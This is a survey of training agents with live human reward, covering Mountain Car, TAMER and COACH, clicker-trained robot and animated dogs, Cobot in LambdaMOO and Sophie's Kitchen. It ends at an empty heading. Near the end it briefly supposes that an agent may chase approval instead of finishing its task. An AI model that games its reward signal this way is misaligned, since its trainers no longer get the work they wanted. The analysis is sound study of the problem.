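# Training agents with live human reward: TAMER, COACH and their successors

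## How a person can train an agent by reacting to what it does

A person can train a computer program or robot by watching it act and signalling approval or disapproval as it does so. The person is called the trainer, the program or robot is the agent, and the signal is live reward. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) surveys systems that take this signal from buttons, speech, gestures and electrical recordings of brain activity. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores. Normally a programmer writes the rule that computes those scores, but with live reward the trainer supplies them, and does not need to know how to program or even how to do the task.

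In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, for example, Knox and Stone (2009) had nineteen people train a simulated car on a standard test problem called Mountain Car. The car starts near the bottom of a valley between two steep hills and must reach the top of one of them. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build momentum. Each person trained cars for three runs of twenty attempts, watching a screen and pressing one key to approve and another to disapprove. The trainers heard instructions but learned nothing about the algorithm, and at least a quarter of them could not program.

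The car's program chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds. Suppose the car reverses up the left-hand slope at the right moment, and the trainer approves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that people typically signal 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they have in mind. If the trainer's press comes half a second later, the program has already made three more choices, and the car may by then be doing something the trainer dislikes. The program receives only a positive number and the time it arrived.

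### States, rewards and values

A few terms from reinforcement learning recur in every method for using that number. The state is the information the agent has about its situation. In Mountain Car, as Sutton and Barto describe it in *Reinforcement Learning*, the state consists of two numbers, the car's position and its velocity. An action is one of the choices open to the agent, which here are forward thrust, reverse thrust and no thrust. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, so that in a particular state the agent might pick forward thrust half the time and reverse thrust the other half.

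Environment reward is a numerical score that the task computes. Mountain Car gives −1 for every time step until the car reaches the goal, so an attempt that takes 120 steps scores −120. Knox and Stone withheld this score from their agents, but they told the trainers to improve it and used it afterwards to grade the results.

Since actions have consequences later on, an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the later rewards count. The quantity to maximise is the sum

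R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes next, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. With γ at 0 only the next reward counts, and the agent is a myopic learner. Mountain Car in its usual form has no discounting (γ is 1), so that every step costs the same.

The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it keeps to its policy, with later rewards discounted. A state's value can differ from the immediate reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives an example in which an agent moves at random over a grid of squares with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving one square, but that square's value is only 8.8 because the agent then lands near the edge of the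 grid, where it loses a point if it bumps into the boundary. It gets a reward of 5 for leaving a second square, which has a value of 5.3 because it leads to a square with a positive value.

An action has a value too: the expected total if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Subtracting the value of the state gives the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where s is the state, a the action, Q the value of the action and V the value of the state. The advantage is how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average under its current policy. To put numbers on it, suppose that from some state in Mountain Car forward thrust leads to the goal in 30 steps on average, and reverse in 50. The two actions are worth −30 and −50. A policy that picks each half of the time gives the state a value of −40, so forward has an advantage of +10 and reverse of −10.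 Now let the policy pick forward nine times out of ten, with everything else unchanged. The value of the state rises to −32 and the advantage of forward drops to +2. Forward is as good as it ever was, but the agent's usual behaviour has nearly caught up with it. Much of the later argument about what trainers mean by their signals turns on this property.

### The training loop

A session repeats the same cycle at every time step. In Knox and Stone's version, the program first adds up the presses that have arrived since the previous step and uses the sum to adjust what it has learned. If the sum is zero, it skips the adjustment, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped because they were satisfied with the result. The program then reads the new state, chooses an action, carries it out and waits for the next step, while the trainer sees the result on the screen and may press again.

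The trainer and the agent may see different things. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a wheeled robot that chose its actions from coarse colour features of a camera image. The trainer saw only the robot and the objects around it, and had to guess from its movements what it had learned.

Methods differ mainly in the adjustment step. Najar and Chetouani distinguish four places where a person's input can enter. A designer can treat the input as reward, perhaps adding it to the environment reward; use it to change the estimated value of an action; use it to change the policy directly; or let it influence only a single decision. In the work they survey, approval and disapproval enter at the first three places. The fourth is mostly for suggestions about what to do next.

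### Which action, and what the signal means

Before writing the adjustment step, a designer has to decide which action the trainer was reacting to. This problem, called credit assignment, is harder when the agent acts quickly. Knox and Stone also had people train agents to play Tetris, where an action is the final placement of a piece. The agent made less than one placement per second, so trainers could react to each one before the next. MacGlashan and colleagues used a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. If a trainer takes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, the action they meant could be 6 to 24 choices back. Knox and Stone judged that trainers can label actions one by one when the actions are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second. They did not work out where the boundary lies. For fast tasks, designers usually assume either a fixed delay or a distribution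 of likely delays, and use it to assign credit to earlier actions.

Even so, the uncertainty covers about a second, which is short by the standards of reinforcement learning. A program that learns checkers from wins and losses gets its first informative reward at the end of the game and has to work out which of many moves deserved it. A human trainer can object to a bad move at once. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) use the checkers example in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, where they suggest that a trainer may disapprove of a move that loses no piece because the trainer knows it will lead to trouble. They had not tested this conjecture about how people teach. If they are right, the trainer's reward already includes a prediction of the move's consequences, which an ordinary reward does not.

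That leaves the question of what the signal means. Researchers have proposed four main readings:

- Live reward is reward to accumulate, like points in a game, and the agent should seek as much of it as possible over time.
- Live reward is a label on an action, a score that already takes the consequences into account, so the agent should learn to predict the score and take the action with the highest prediction (this is the reading in TAMER, the framework Knox and Stone introduced).
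- Live reward is evidence of the right action, from a trainer who is sometimes mistaken, and the agent should weigh it as it would any unreliable testimony.
- Live reward is a comparison with current behaviour, positive when an action improves on what the agent usually does and negative when it falls short (this is the reading in COACH, the algorithm of MacGlashan and colleagues).

The practical difference is clearest when the trainer stops giving feedback, which happens often because trainers tend to give less as the agent improves. Suppose the car now drives well and the trainer stops pressing. If live reward is something to accumulate, silence normally counts as zero. Behaviour that used to earn points now earns none, so the agent lowers its estimate of that behaviour's value. An agent that learns labels in Knox and Stone's manner changes nothing, and neither does one that keeps a simple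 tally of the evidence, since it has no new evidence to add. On the comparison reading, zero is the correct signal for an action the agent already takes every time, because that action's advantage has shrunk to zero.

Surveys disagree on how to classify the methods. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) divides them into reward-like and value-like, and puts Advise, a 2013 method that allows for trainer error, in the reward-like group. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes Advise as treating signals as labels on the policy. Bahrpeyma's description seems better, because the formula that Zhang and colleagues give for Advise depends on how many more times the trainer marked an action right than wrong, and does not add up future signals.

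There is similar confusion about TAMER, which some writers say learns a reward and others say learns a value. The two are the same for a myopic learner. When γ is 0, every term after the first in the discounted sum of rewards is zero, so the value of an action is just the reward the agent expects for it.

Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests with artificial trainers, whether an algorithm settled on a good policy depended critically on whether the feedback signals meant what the algorithm assumed. Bahrpeyma even calls the recognition that human feedback is not ordinary reward the central theoretical contribution of this line of work.

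### Demonstrations, clip comparisons and the case for live reward

A person can also teach an agent by demonstration, performing the task while the agent records what to copy. This conveys more per second than a key press because it shows the right action, but someone has to be able to perform the task. Knox and Stone point to robots with more moving parts than a simple interface can control, and to simulated helicopters that only an expert can fly. With plain copying, small errors also carry the agent into situations the demonstrator never entered, where it has nothing to copy and makes larger errors. Live reward applies to whatever situations the agent actually enters. Knox and colleagues add that criticising is arguably less mentally taxing than steering by remote control, though they give no measurements.

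Another alternative is to compare recorded clips. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017), a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The program fits a reward function to these choices and then trains the agent to maximise it. The fitting step assumes that the probability of preferring a clip is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If the function assigns totals of 2 and 1 to a pair of clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. Reaction time doesn't matter, because the person judges a clip with a definite beginning and end, but the program still has to work out which moments in the clip made the difference. The method can work with judgements covering as little as 1% of the agent's actions. However, Zhang and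 colleagues note that comparing two clips may take more time and thought per judgement. The person also has to wait for the program to refit its reward function and retrain the agent, whereas a live reward can change the agent's next move.

The case for live reward is strongest when a person can recognise good behaviour but can neither produce it nor write a formula for it, and when the agent cannot practise many times. Knox and colleagues give the example of a robotic car, which cannot make a thousand attempts at learning to drive on mountain roads. MacGlashan and colleagues trained their robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes, including the time spent checking that it worked. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew the algorithm well, so a newcomer would probably take longer. Knox and Stone's trainers were mostly new to the method, but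 their agents still learned good policies within a few attempts, faster than the programs that learned alone. Given many more attempts, well-tuned programs without a trainer reached higher peak performance.

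## Animal clicker training and the first trainable robot dogs

Dog trainers had to deal with late rewards long before programmers did. If a dog sits and then stands up to take a biscuit, the biscuit rewards it for standing. Clicker training avoids this with a small hand-held device that the trainer clicks at the moment the dog does the right thing, so the food can come a little later. In the early 2000s, two research groups borrowed the method so that ordinary people could train artificial dogs, one robotic and one animated.

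Clicker training grew out of the work of B. F. Skinner, an American psychologist who studied how the consequences of behaviour change it. In his early experiments, a machine delivered food when a rat pressed a lever. According to Peterson (2001), in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Skinner first trained an animal by hand in 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball down a miniature alley with its beak. Skinner called the technique shaping: rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour the trainer wants. The word first appeared in print in 1951, in a magazine article by Skinner that also contained the first published description of a clicker as a training tool. Knox and Stone point out that reinforcement learning researchers often use "shaping" to mean combining a person's signals with the environment reward, but here it has Skinner's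 meaning.

### From the first click to a trained dog

A click initially means nothing to a dog, so training starts by pairing it with food. The trainer clicks and immediately gives a treat, and repeats this until the dog gets visibly excited at the sound. This takes about 20 to 50 repetitions, according to Kaplan and Oudeyer's patent *Training of autonomous robots*, filed in 2002. Food is a primary reinforcer, meaning it works without any training, and the click becomes a secondary reinforcer because the dog has learned that food follows it.

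The trainer can now mark behaviour with a click. To teach a dog to spin clockwise, the trainer first clicks when it moves its head even slightly to the right. Once the dog does this reliably, the trainer clicks only if it turns its body as well. The trainer keeps raising the standard until the dog completes a full circle.

Trainers mostly use their judgement to decide when to raise the requirement, but Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, used a fixed rule in an experiment where puppies learned to sit for longer and longer. A puppy first had to sit for one second. Three successes in a row added three seconds to the requirement, and two failures in a row took three seconds off.

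Skinner gave a public demonstration in 1952, after a reporter from *LOOK* magazine challenged him to make a Dalmatian called Agnes run up a wall. He first paired the photographer's flash with cubes of beef so that he could use it in place of a clicker. He stuck horizontal stripes on the wall and triggered the flash each time Agnes's head rose above the current stripe. She was running up the wall within twenty minutes. Peterson thinks Skinner was lucky with the breed, since Dalmatians are keen jumpers. He also thinks the stripes gave Agnes something to aim at.

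Waiting for a dog to do something by chance can take a long time, so trainers also use luring. They hold food in front of the dog's nose and move it to lead the dog into position. Kaplan and Oudeyer note that luring works only for positions and simple movements.

A clicker trainer introduces the command only once the dog performs the behaviour reliably, saying the word just before or just after it. Many owners instead chant "sit" while pushing the dog's rear to the floor. The dog then hears the word while it is still standing, and hears it so often that it can't tell which part of its behaviour the word goes with.

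Finally, the trainer gives food for only some correct performances. The trainer can't stop giving food altogether, because a click that never leads to food soon stops reinforcing behavior. *How clicker training works* (Feng, Howell and Bennett, 2016) describes an experiment in which Skinner paired a sound with food sixty times for each of four rats, then gave them a lever that produced only the sound. The rats pressed it rapidly at first, but almost stopped within 30 to 50 trials. In a later study, horses that had learned to associate a signal with food pushed a flap for the signal alone more often than untrained horses did, but the difference disappeared by the second half hour.

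### How delay weakens a reward

Animals learn much more slowly when the reward is late. Feng and colleagues cite a 1948 experiment by Grice in which rats learned to choose between black and white. The median rat needed 20 trials when food came immediately and 580 when it came five seconds late. When the food came five seconds late but a signal predicting it came immediately, the median was 155 trials.

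Delaying a reward by one second may be enough to impair dogs' learning. In *The Effects of Delayed Positive Reinforcement on Learning in Dogs*, Browne (2015) tested whether pet dogs could discover that putting their heads into a box produced food. Of the dogs given food immediately, 60% learned the task, compared with 25% of those given food after one second and 40% of those that heard an immediate beep and got food a second later. Each group had only twenty dogs, and the differences fell just short of statistical significance. The dogs that learned with the beep were also no quicker than those that learned with the delay alone.

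Browne also filmed owners at dog-training clubs. Their praise came 0.62 seconds after the behaviour on average and their food after 0.98 seconds, so the delays that hurt learning in the laboratory are normal in practice. Browne suggests that body language helps dogs learn despite these delays. In about three-quarters of the trials in a further study, owners moved a hand or made some other gesture before they gave any deliberate feedback. These gestures came 0.31 seconds after the behaviour on average, but a program that receives only key presses cannot detect them.

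Researchers have proposed that a click might help by acting as a reward itself, by marking the moment of the correct behaviour, or by bridging the gap until the food comes. Feng and colleagues point out that these explanations lead to different predictions. If the click is a reward, it has to be paired with food first, but can then teach a new behaviour by itself for a while. If it only marks the moment, any noticeable sound should work, even one the animal has never heard with food. If it bridges the gap, a signal that fills more of the delay should work better. They conclude that clicks probably act as rewards and may also serve the other two functions.

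The evidence that clickers speed up training is weak. Feng and colleagues found five studies that compared a signal plus food with food alone, and only one of them, on dwarf goats, found faster learning with the signal. Smith and Davis (2008) found that dogs trained with a clicker took as long to learn as dogs trained with food alone, but kept responding for longer after the food stopped. In the sitting experiment by Gilchrist and colleagues, puppies that got only food learned to sit for longer than puppies that got a spoken word and food, while the clicker group fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. Two further experiments, on touching objects with the nose, showed no differences.

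*What's in a Click?* (Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues, 2020) reports a medium-sized benefit across six studies, but it compared clicker training with a period of no training at all. The result therefore shows that the whole procedure works, but not how much the click adds. The click may have made little difference in many of these experiments because the trainers could deliver the food quickly anyway. Another reason, Feng and colleagues suggest, is that the studies did not restrict the animals' food beforehand and, where they gave a figure, had paired the click with food only twenty times. Skinner used between 50 and 200 pairings.

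### Teaching a robot dog to dig

Roboticists used animal training methods before they tried clicker training. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky, 1997) used well-timed rewards to modify the built-in behaviours of Amelia, a wheeled robot with a gripper and a colour camera. *Application of a model of instrumental conditioning to mobile robot control* (Saksida and Touretzky, 1997) derived all of its tasks from a single built-in behaviour, pursuing objects.

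Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer worked with AIBO, a four-legged robot dog that Sony sold as an entertainment product. AIBO came with many ready-made behaviours. It often chased and kicked a ball, but it almost never performed some of its dances and gymnastic moves, and the researchers wanted owners to be able to trigger these on command. They first tried waiting for the robot to perform a behaviour and then naming it, but with so many behaviours the wait was too long.

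In the final method, the robot's behaviours form a network in which each behaviour is linked to those that can follow it, and each link has a probability. When the trainer says "good", the secondary reinforcer, the robot tries behaviours close to the current one in the network. "Bravo" or a pat on the head is the primary reinforcer, and it makes the program store what the robot has just done. If the trainer stays silent, the robot tries something else.

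Kaplan and Oudeyer give the example of teaching AIBO to dig, which it does by sitting down and scratching the ground with its left front paw. The robot walks and then kicks, and the trainer says nothing. When it sits down, the trainer says "good", because digging starts from a sitting position. The robot then tries things it can do while sitting. It pushes with both front legs and gets no response, then lifts its left front leg as if to wave and gets another "good". After a few more movements of that leg, it digs, and the trainer says "Bravo" and then the command word.

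At this point the program cannot determine whether the word refers to digging alone or to the whole sequence of sitting, waving and digging. To find out, the robot performs the whole sequence. If the trainer praises it, the word means the sequence. If not, the robot tries shorter and shorter versions until it gets praise or only the digging is left.

A clicker trainer normally follows each click with food, whereas AIBO could hear "good" several times before any "Bravo", so "good" is more like what Westlund (2018) calls a keep-going signal. In the basic version, "good" only directs the robot's search and teaches it nothing lasting about which behaviours are good in which situations. Kaplan and Oudeyer describe a more complex version in which "good" also raises the probability of the transition the robot has just made, so that over time the robot favours the transitions its owner likes. Both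 versions largely avoid the credit assignment problem because the robot chooses whole behaviours, such as sitting down.

The researchers asked several people to try it. People who had never trained a dog didn't find the technique natural, but they understood it easily and came to treat it as a game. After teaching the robot to dig, they competed to teach it rarer and funnier behaviours, often starting from a command it had already learned. The main difficulty was that trainers could not see the network, so a movement that looked to them like a step towards the goal might not be linked to it.

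### A simulated dog that learned its own commands

*Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (Blumberg, Downie and colleagues, 2002) describes an animated dog that people could train with clicks, treats, spoken commands and a virtual hand for luring. Its learning was closer to ordinary reinforcement learning than AIBO's. The program kept a set of rules, each pairing a condition with an action, and favoured the rules that had led to reward. A rule might at first be to sit in any circumstances. When sitting earned a reward, the program raised that rule's value and checked what the dog had heard around the time it began to sit. If rewards came more reliably with a particular sound, the program added a narrower rule, to sit on hearing that sound.

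When the trainer lured the dog to the floor with a hand and gave it a treat, the program compared the path of the dog's body with the dog's existing actions. If the path matched lying down, the program credited that action rather than following the hand, which would be of no use once the hand was gone. If the path matched no existing action, the program could store it as a new one. Knox and Stone found this system especially interesting because the dog could learn sequences of several actions and associate them with spoken cues.

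They also criticised both research groups for not evaluating their robot dogs with an explicit measure of performance, which left it unclear whether the methods would work on more complex tasks. The criticism is fair. Kaplan and Oudeyer's account gives no success rates or training times, although they could easily have counted how many behaviours AIBO went through before it dug, with and without the word "good". The omission is more understandable because AIBO was meant to entertain, and its trainers evidently enjoyed themselves.

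### Where the analogy breaks down

Skinner told would-be trainers that they would need "something your subject wants, say food" (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record*, Chapter 46). A hungry dog wants food without being trained to. For the robot dog AIBO, Kaplan and Oudeyer considered a recharged battery as the equivalent, but they found such natural rewards hard to use, so they programmed the robot to treat "Bravo" as a reward. They could then condition it to treat "good" as a reward too by pairing the two words more than thirty times. Or they could press its left front foot twice, and the robot would register the next signal as a secondary reinforcer without the repeated pairing.

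Designers can build in drives of other kinds. In *Reinforcement Learning of Hierarchical Skills on the Sony Aibo robot*, Soni and Singh used an AIBO programmed with a form of intrinsic motivation, which leads it to practise skills for their own sake. But a program has only the drives that someone gives it. Unless the designer provides for these effects, it doesn't get full after fifty rewards, and "good" doesn't lose its effect if "Bravo" never comes. Even luring depends on a drive. A dog will follow food without being taught, but MacGlashan and colleagues had to train their wheeled robot to follow a ball before they could use the ball as a lure.

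Grice's rats linked food to what they had just done without anyone telling them how long the delay might be, and they learned the link less well as the delay grew. A program has no such tendency, so its designer also has to specify how far back in time a signal applies.

Knox and Stone describe clicker training as the case in which the trainer gives only positive signals. Most later systems, including their own, also accept disapproval. With AIBO, silence after a behaviour led the robot to try something else, but when the trainer can object to a bad action, silence may mean that the action was acceptable.

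The analogy fits the person doing the training better. Shaping requires the trainer to stop rewarding behaviour that used to be good enough. For example, the trainer clicks for a turn of the head at the start of the lesson but no longer does by the end. Knox and Stone suspected that people who train programs also expect more as the agent improves, though they had not tested this. If they are right, a program that treats each signal as a fixed score for an action will receive contradictory scores for it.

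## Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen: live reward used as ordinary reward, 2000 to 2008

The researchers who built the trainable dogs recorded little about how people trained them. Two other projects from the same decade logged every signal people gave to Cobot, a program in an online chat community, and Sophie, a simulated robot in a cake-baking game. Both ran standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which treated live reward as a quantity to accumulate. The logs showed that people also used reward for purposes these algorithms did not allow for.

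### A chat program that anyone could reward

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded in 1990 at the research laboratory Xerox PARC. Users move through the rooms of a mansion, talk to whoever is there and act by typing verbs. If someone types "comfort buster", everyone in the room reads that this person comforts Buster.

Cobot connected as an ordinary user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held between five and twenty people. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes how it first became popular by answering questions about who talked to whom. At that stage it mostly responded to what users did. In May 2000 the researchers let it speak on its own initiative and used reinforcement learning to find out what people wanted from it.

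Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two people it had never seen interact, or comment on the mood of the room ("It sure is quiet"). Four actions raised sports or politics, either by proposing the topic or by quoting a sentence from the *Boston Globe*. The remaining two started a roll call, a LambdaMOO word game in which someone announces a sentiment, such as being tired of a story in the news, and everyone who agrees joins in.

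Any user could reward or punish Cobot at any time by typing "reward" or "punish". The program also accepted verbs that people already used on each other, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them less weight. It credited every signal to whichever of its nine actions it had taken most recently, and the learning algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. Because these actions were minutes apart, the trainer's reaction time hardly mattered. However, Cobot still replied to people who addressed it, and some users rewarded or punished those replies. The program could not recognise this, so it credited the signal to the last of the nine actions it had taken.

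### Learning each user's preferences separately

Cobot kept separate preferences for each user and combined those of the people present whenever it chose an action. Isbell and colleagues chose this design because a single learner would have had to discover that it mattered who was in the room. Feedback was also scarce, at fewer than 700 rewards and punishments a month, and adding the presence or absence of some 250 people to the state would have slowed learning. Finally, the researchers expected a few enthusiasts to do much of the training, and did not want them to determine how Cobot behaved towards everyone else.

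The state for each user included how active that user was, how many of their regular companions were present, what kinds of verbs people had been using, which room Cobot was in and whether anyone had recently started a roll call. One extra, constant feature was always 1 when the user was there. For each feature, the program stored one weight per action, starting at zero. A positive weight made the action more likely when the feature was present. The weights on the constant feature therefore represented the user's general preferences, and the other weights represented how those preferences changed with circumstances.

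Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that Cobot took 63,123 actions between 10 May and 10 October 2000, and that people rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. The feedback came from 254 users, but 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer and only 15 responded to 50 or more. The most active trainer the researchers describe, User M, responded to 594.

For most users, Cobot learned to choose almost evenly among the nine actions, because they had either given too little feedback or had no consistent preference. User M clearly liked roll calls, and Cobot learned from M's feedback to choose them 99% of the time. User S gave feedback on only 69 actions, but Cobot still learned to favour comments on the mood of the room, choosing them 38% of the time, compared with 11% for an even choice. When either user entered the Living Room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that person's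 preferences.

A few users' preferences depended on the situation. To detect this, the researchers measured the angle between the weights for a feature and the weights for the user's general preferences. A small angle means the feature makes little difference to which actions the user prefers. For User O, the angle for features describing recent roll calls was about 40 degrees, and O seemed to dislike roll calls when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its private room and trained it there, where P's preferences apparently differed from those in the Living Room.

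Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was a poor measure of success. The average reward per action fell over the five months, which in an ordinary experiment would mean that the agent was getting worse. But Users M and S gave less feedback as time went on, even though Cobot was learning to do what they had rewarded. The researchers thought that people got bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot.

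Without it, they had to judge Cobot by whether its policy matched the rewards it had received. For Users M and S the match was close, which shows that the algorithm learned from their feedback. The match is weaker evidence that they liked the result, because a bored user and a satisfied user may both stop typing "reward". The researchers also acknowledged that nobody could realistically repeat the experiment, since it depended on one community over a particular few months.

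### Baking a cake with a reward slider

Andrea Thomaz, Guy Hoffman and Cynthia Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab studied trainers under more controlled conditions. They built Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which an agent called Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Sophie has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven.

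Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. It can hold only one thing at a time, so even a simple cake takes many steps. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, lists a successful sequence of 28 actions. The game has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with an environment reward of −1. Every state except the goal also carries a penalty of 0.04, to encourage short solutions.

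The trainer gives live reward by dragging the mouse up, which makes a bar greener, or down, which makes it redder. Releasing the button sends the reward as a number between −1 and 1. Sophie keeps acting in the meantime.

Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After every action it makes the adjustment

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

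where r is the reward, s′ is the new state and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value among the actions available there. The learning rate α, here 0.3, sets how far the estimate moves each time. The discount factor γ is 0.75.

Suppose all the estimates are zero, Sophie picks up the bowl, and the trainer sends a reward of 1. Ignoring the small penalty, the value of picking up the bowl in that state rises to 0.3. If another action leads to that state on the next attempt, that action's value rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, even if the trainer sends nothing. Repeated attempts spread the credit to earlier actions. But the trainer sees no immediate effect, because the new estimate for picking up the bowl only matters when Sophie is in the same state again.

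*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes the first experiment, in which eighteen people trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary. An experimenter then tested whether Sophie could bake the cake alone, and paid each participant between $5 and $10 depending on how far Sophie got. The participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, so they were not all beginners. Only one failed to teach Sophie the task.

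### Encouragement and advice

On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against the researchers' initial assumption that rewards were mostly positive because Sophie improved, giving people more to approve of.

People may have favoured positive reward because they were trying to encourage Sophie, and some said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on punishment because it had no visible effect. To investigate the first explanation, the researchers later gave trainers a separate channel for encouragement. According to CogSci Summaries, a website that summarises research papers, this made the balance of positive and negative reward more even. If so, some of the original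 positive rewards were probably meant to motivate Sophie rather than to judge what it had done.

Trainers also used reward to tell Sophie what to do next. They could click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. The instructions described these object rewards as feedback messages, and the algorithm ignored which object the trainer had clicked. If trainers had used them as feedback, most should have been about the object Sophie had just used, but for eight of the eighteen trainers, fewer than half were.

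The clearest evidence comes from rewards that trainers gave to an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. Leaving these objects on the shelf doesn't help make the cake, so Thomaz and colleagues interpreted the reward as a request to pick the object up. Fifteen of the eighteen trainers gave at least one such reward. Many also said in interviews that they had used, or tried to use, object rewards to show Sophie what to use next.

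The interface may have encouraged this, because clicking on a bowl is a natural way to ask for it, while a plain approval key gives no way to pick out an object. The experiment shows that people want to give directions and will use a reward channel to do so, but it doesn't show how often they would do this with a single key.

The trainers also adapted to the agent. Many stopped using object rewards, correctly reporting that these "did not seem to be working". The trainers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. They said this was because they had realised that the feedback was helping. Cobot's users gave less feedback over time, but they were unpaid and had five months to lose interest, whereas Sophie's trainers had a single session and were paid according to the result.

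### Guidance, gaze and undo

Thomaz and Breazeal then redesigned the agent to suit the way people had tried to teach it, as they explain in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2005). The first change was a separate guidance channel. A trainer could right-click on an object to put a yellow square around it, and Sophie paused briefly before each action to allow time for this. If the trainer had marked an object, such as the bowl, Sophie chose at random among the actions that involved it. Otherwise it chose among the actions with the highest estimated values. Guidance affected only the choice of action, and the trainer could still reward or punish the result.

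Thomaz tested guidance with an expert who trained twenty agents by a strict procedure, and then with ordinary players. When guidance was available, Sophie learned the task in fewer actions and attempts, failed less often and reached its first success sooner. Part of this gain presumably came from the extra information, because a trainer who can point at the bowl doesn't have to wait for Sophie to try it by chance.

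The second change made Sophie's uncertainty visible. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each action it was considering. If several actions had nearly equal values, it looked from one object to another, which gave the trainer more time to step in. If one action was clearly best, it acted sooner. Thomaz found that, with this behaviour, people gave more guidance when Sophie had many options and less when it had few.

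Thomaz reports a related experiment with Leonardo, a physical robot. People taught it the names of buttons by pointing and speaking, then had it switch all the buttons on. The whole task took an average of 105 seconds when Leonardo used its gaze and other movements to show what it was attending to, and 176 seconds when it did not, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In sessions with at least two errors, the averages were 112 and 293 seconds. There was little difference in sessions with one error or none, which suggests that the cues mainly helped people notice and correct misunderstandings. However, the cues may also have affected the number of errors, so comparing only the sessions with at least two errors is less reliable than comparing all of them.

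The third change made Sophie respond to punishment by reversing its last action if it could. Thomaz argued that negative feedback means both that the learner's last action was bad and that the learner should now try to correct the situation. A reward below −0.25 still lowered the action's estimated value, but Sophie then also turned back, put down what it had picked up, or picked up what it had put down. It could not reverse the use of one object on another, such as adding flour to the bowl.

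Thomaz tested this version against the original with 97 people who played over the web. The version with undo had significantly fewer failed attempts, both overall and before the first success (p < .001 for each). It also needed fewer actions to learn the task, but the evidence for this was weak (p = .09). If Sophie turns towards the oven while holding the eggs, a trainer who objects in time can make it turn back before the attempt fails. But undoing an action takes a step, and the agent still has to learn what to do instead, which may explain why the reduction in actions was less clear.

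*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a later version of TAMER that accepts feedback on what a robot intends to do as well as on what it has done. This could be useful in a real robot, because a person can object before any harm is done and the robot can learn to avoid an accident without having one.

### Why ordinary reward is a poor model of a trainer

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the same action in the same state has the same expected reward throughout training, and that reward refers only to actions the agent has already taken. The trainers of Cobot and Sophie violated both assumptions. They got bored, used reward to encourage the agent, changed how they rewarded it because it had improved, and gave reward for actions it had not yet taken.

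When a trainer gives a reward as guidance for the next action, a standard learner can reinforce the wrong action. Suppose Sophie has just mistakenly put the empty bowl back on the shelf. The trainer wants Sophie to pick it up again and sends a reward of 1 with the mouse pointer on the bowl. Q-learning credits the reward to the last action, so the value of putting the bowl back rises from 0 to 0.3.

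Even so, seventeen of the eighteen original trainers succeeded with plain Q-learning, and Cobot learned what User M liked. A standard learner can evidently learn despite some misread signals if enough of the others are informative. Sophie's trainers gave feedback on most actions in a small, predictable world, and User M's preferences stayed much the same. Misread signals would do more harm in a task with faster actions or less frequent feedback.

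The redesigned Sophie gave people better ways to express some of what they meant. Guidance, gaze and undo all affected which action the agent chose next, but the Q-learning formula stayed the same. Sophie still added up present and future rewards with a discount factor of 0.75, as if a trainer's approval were a goal in itself. Since people give more approval than disapproval, such an agent may gain more by continuing to collect approval than by finishing the task.

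## Treating live reward as a label on recent actions, 2008 to 2009

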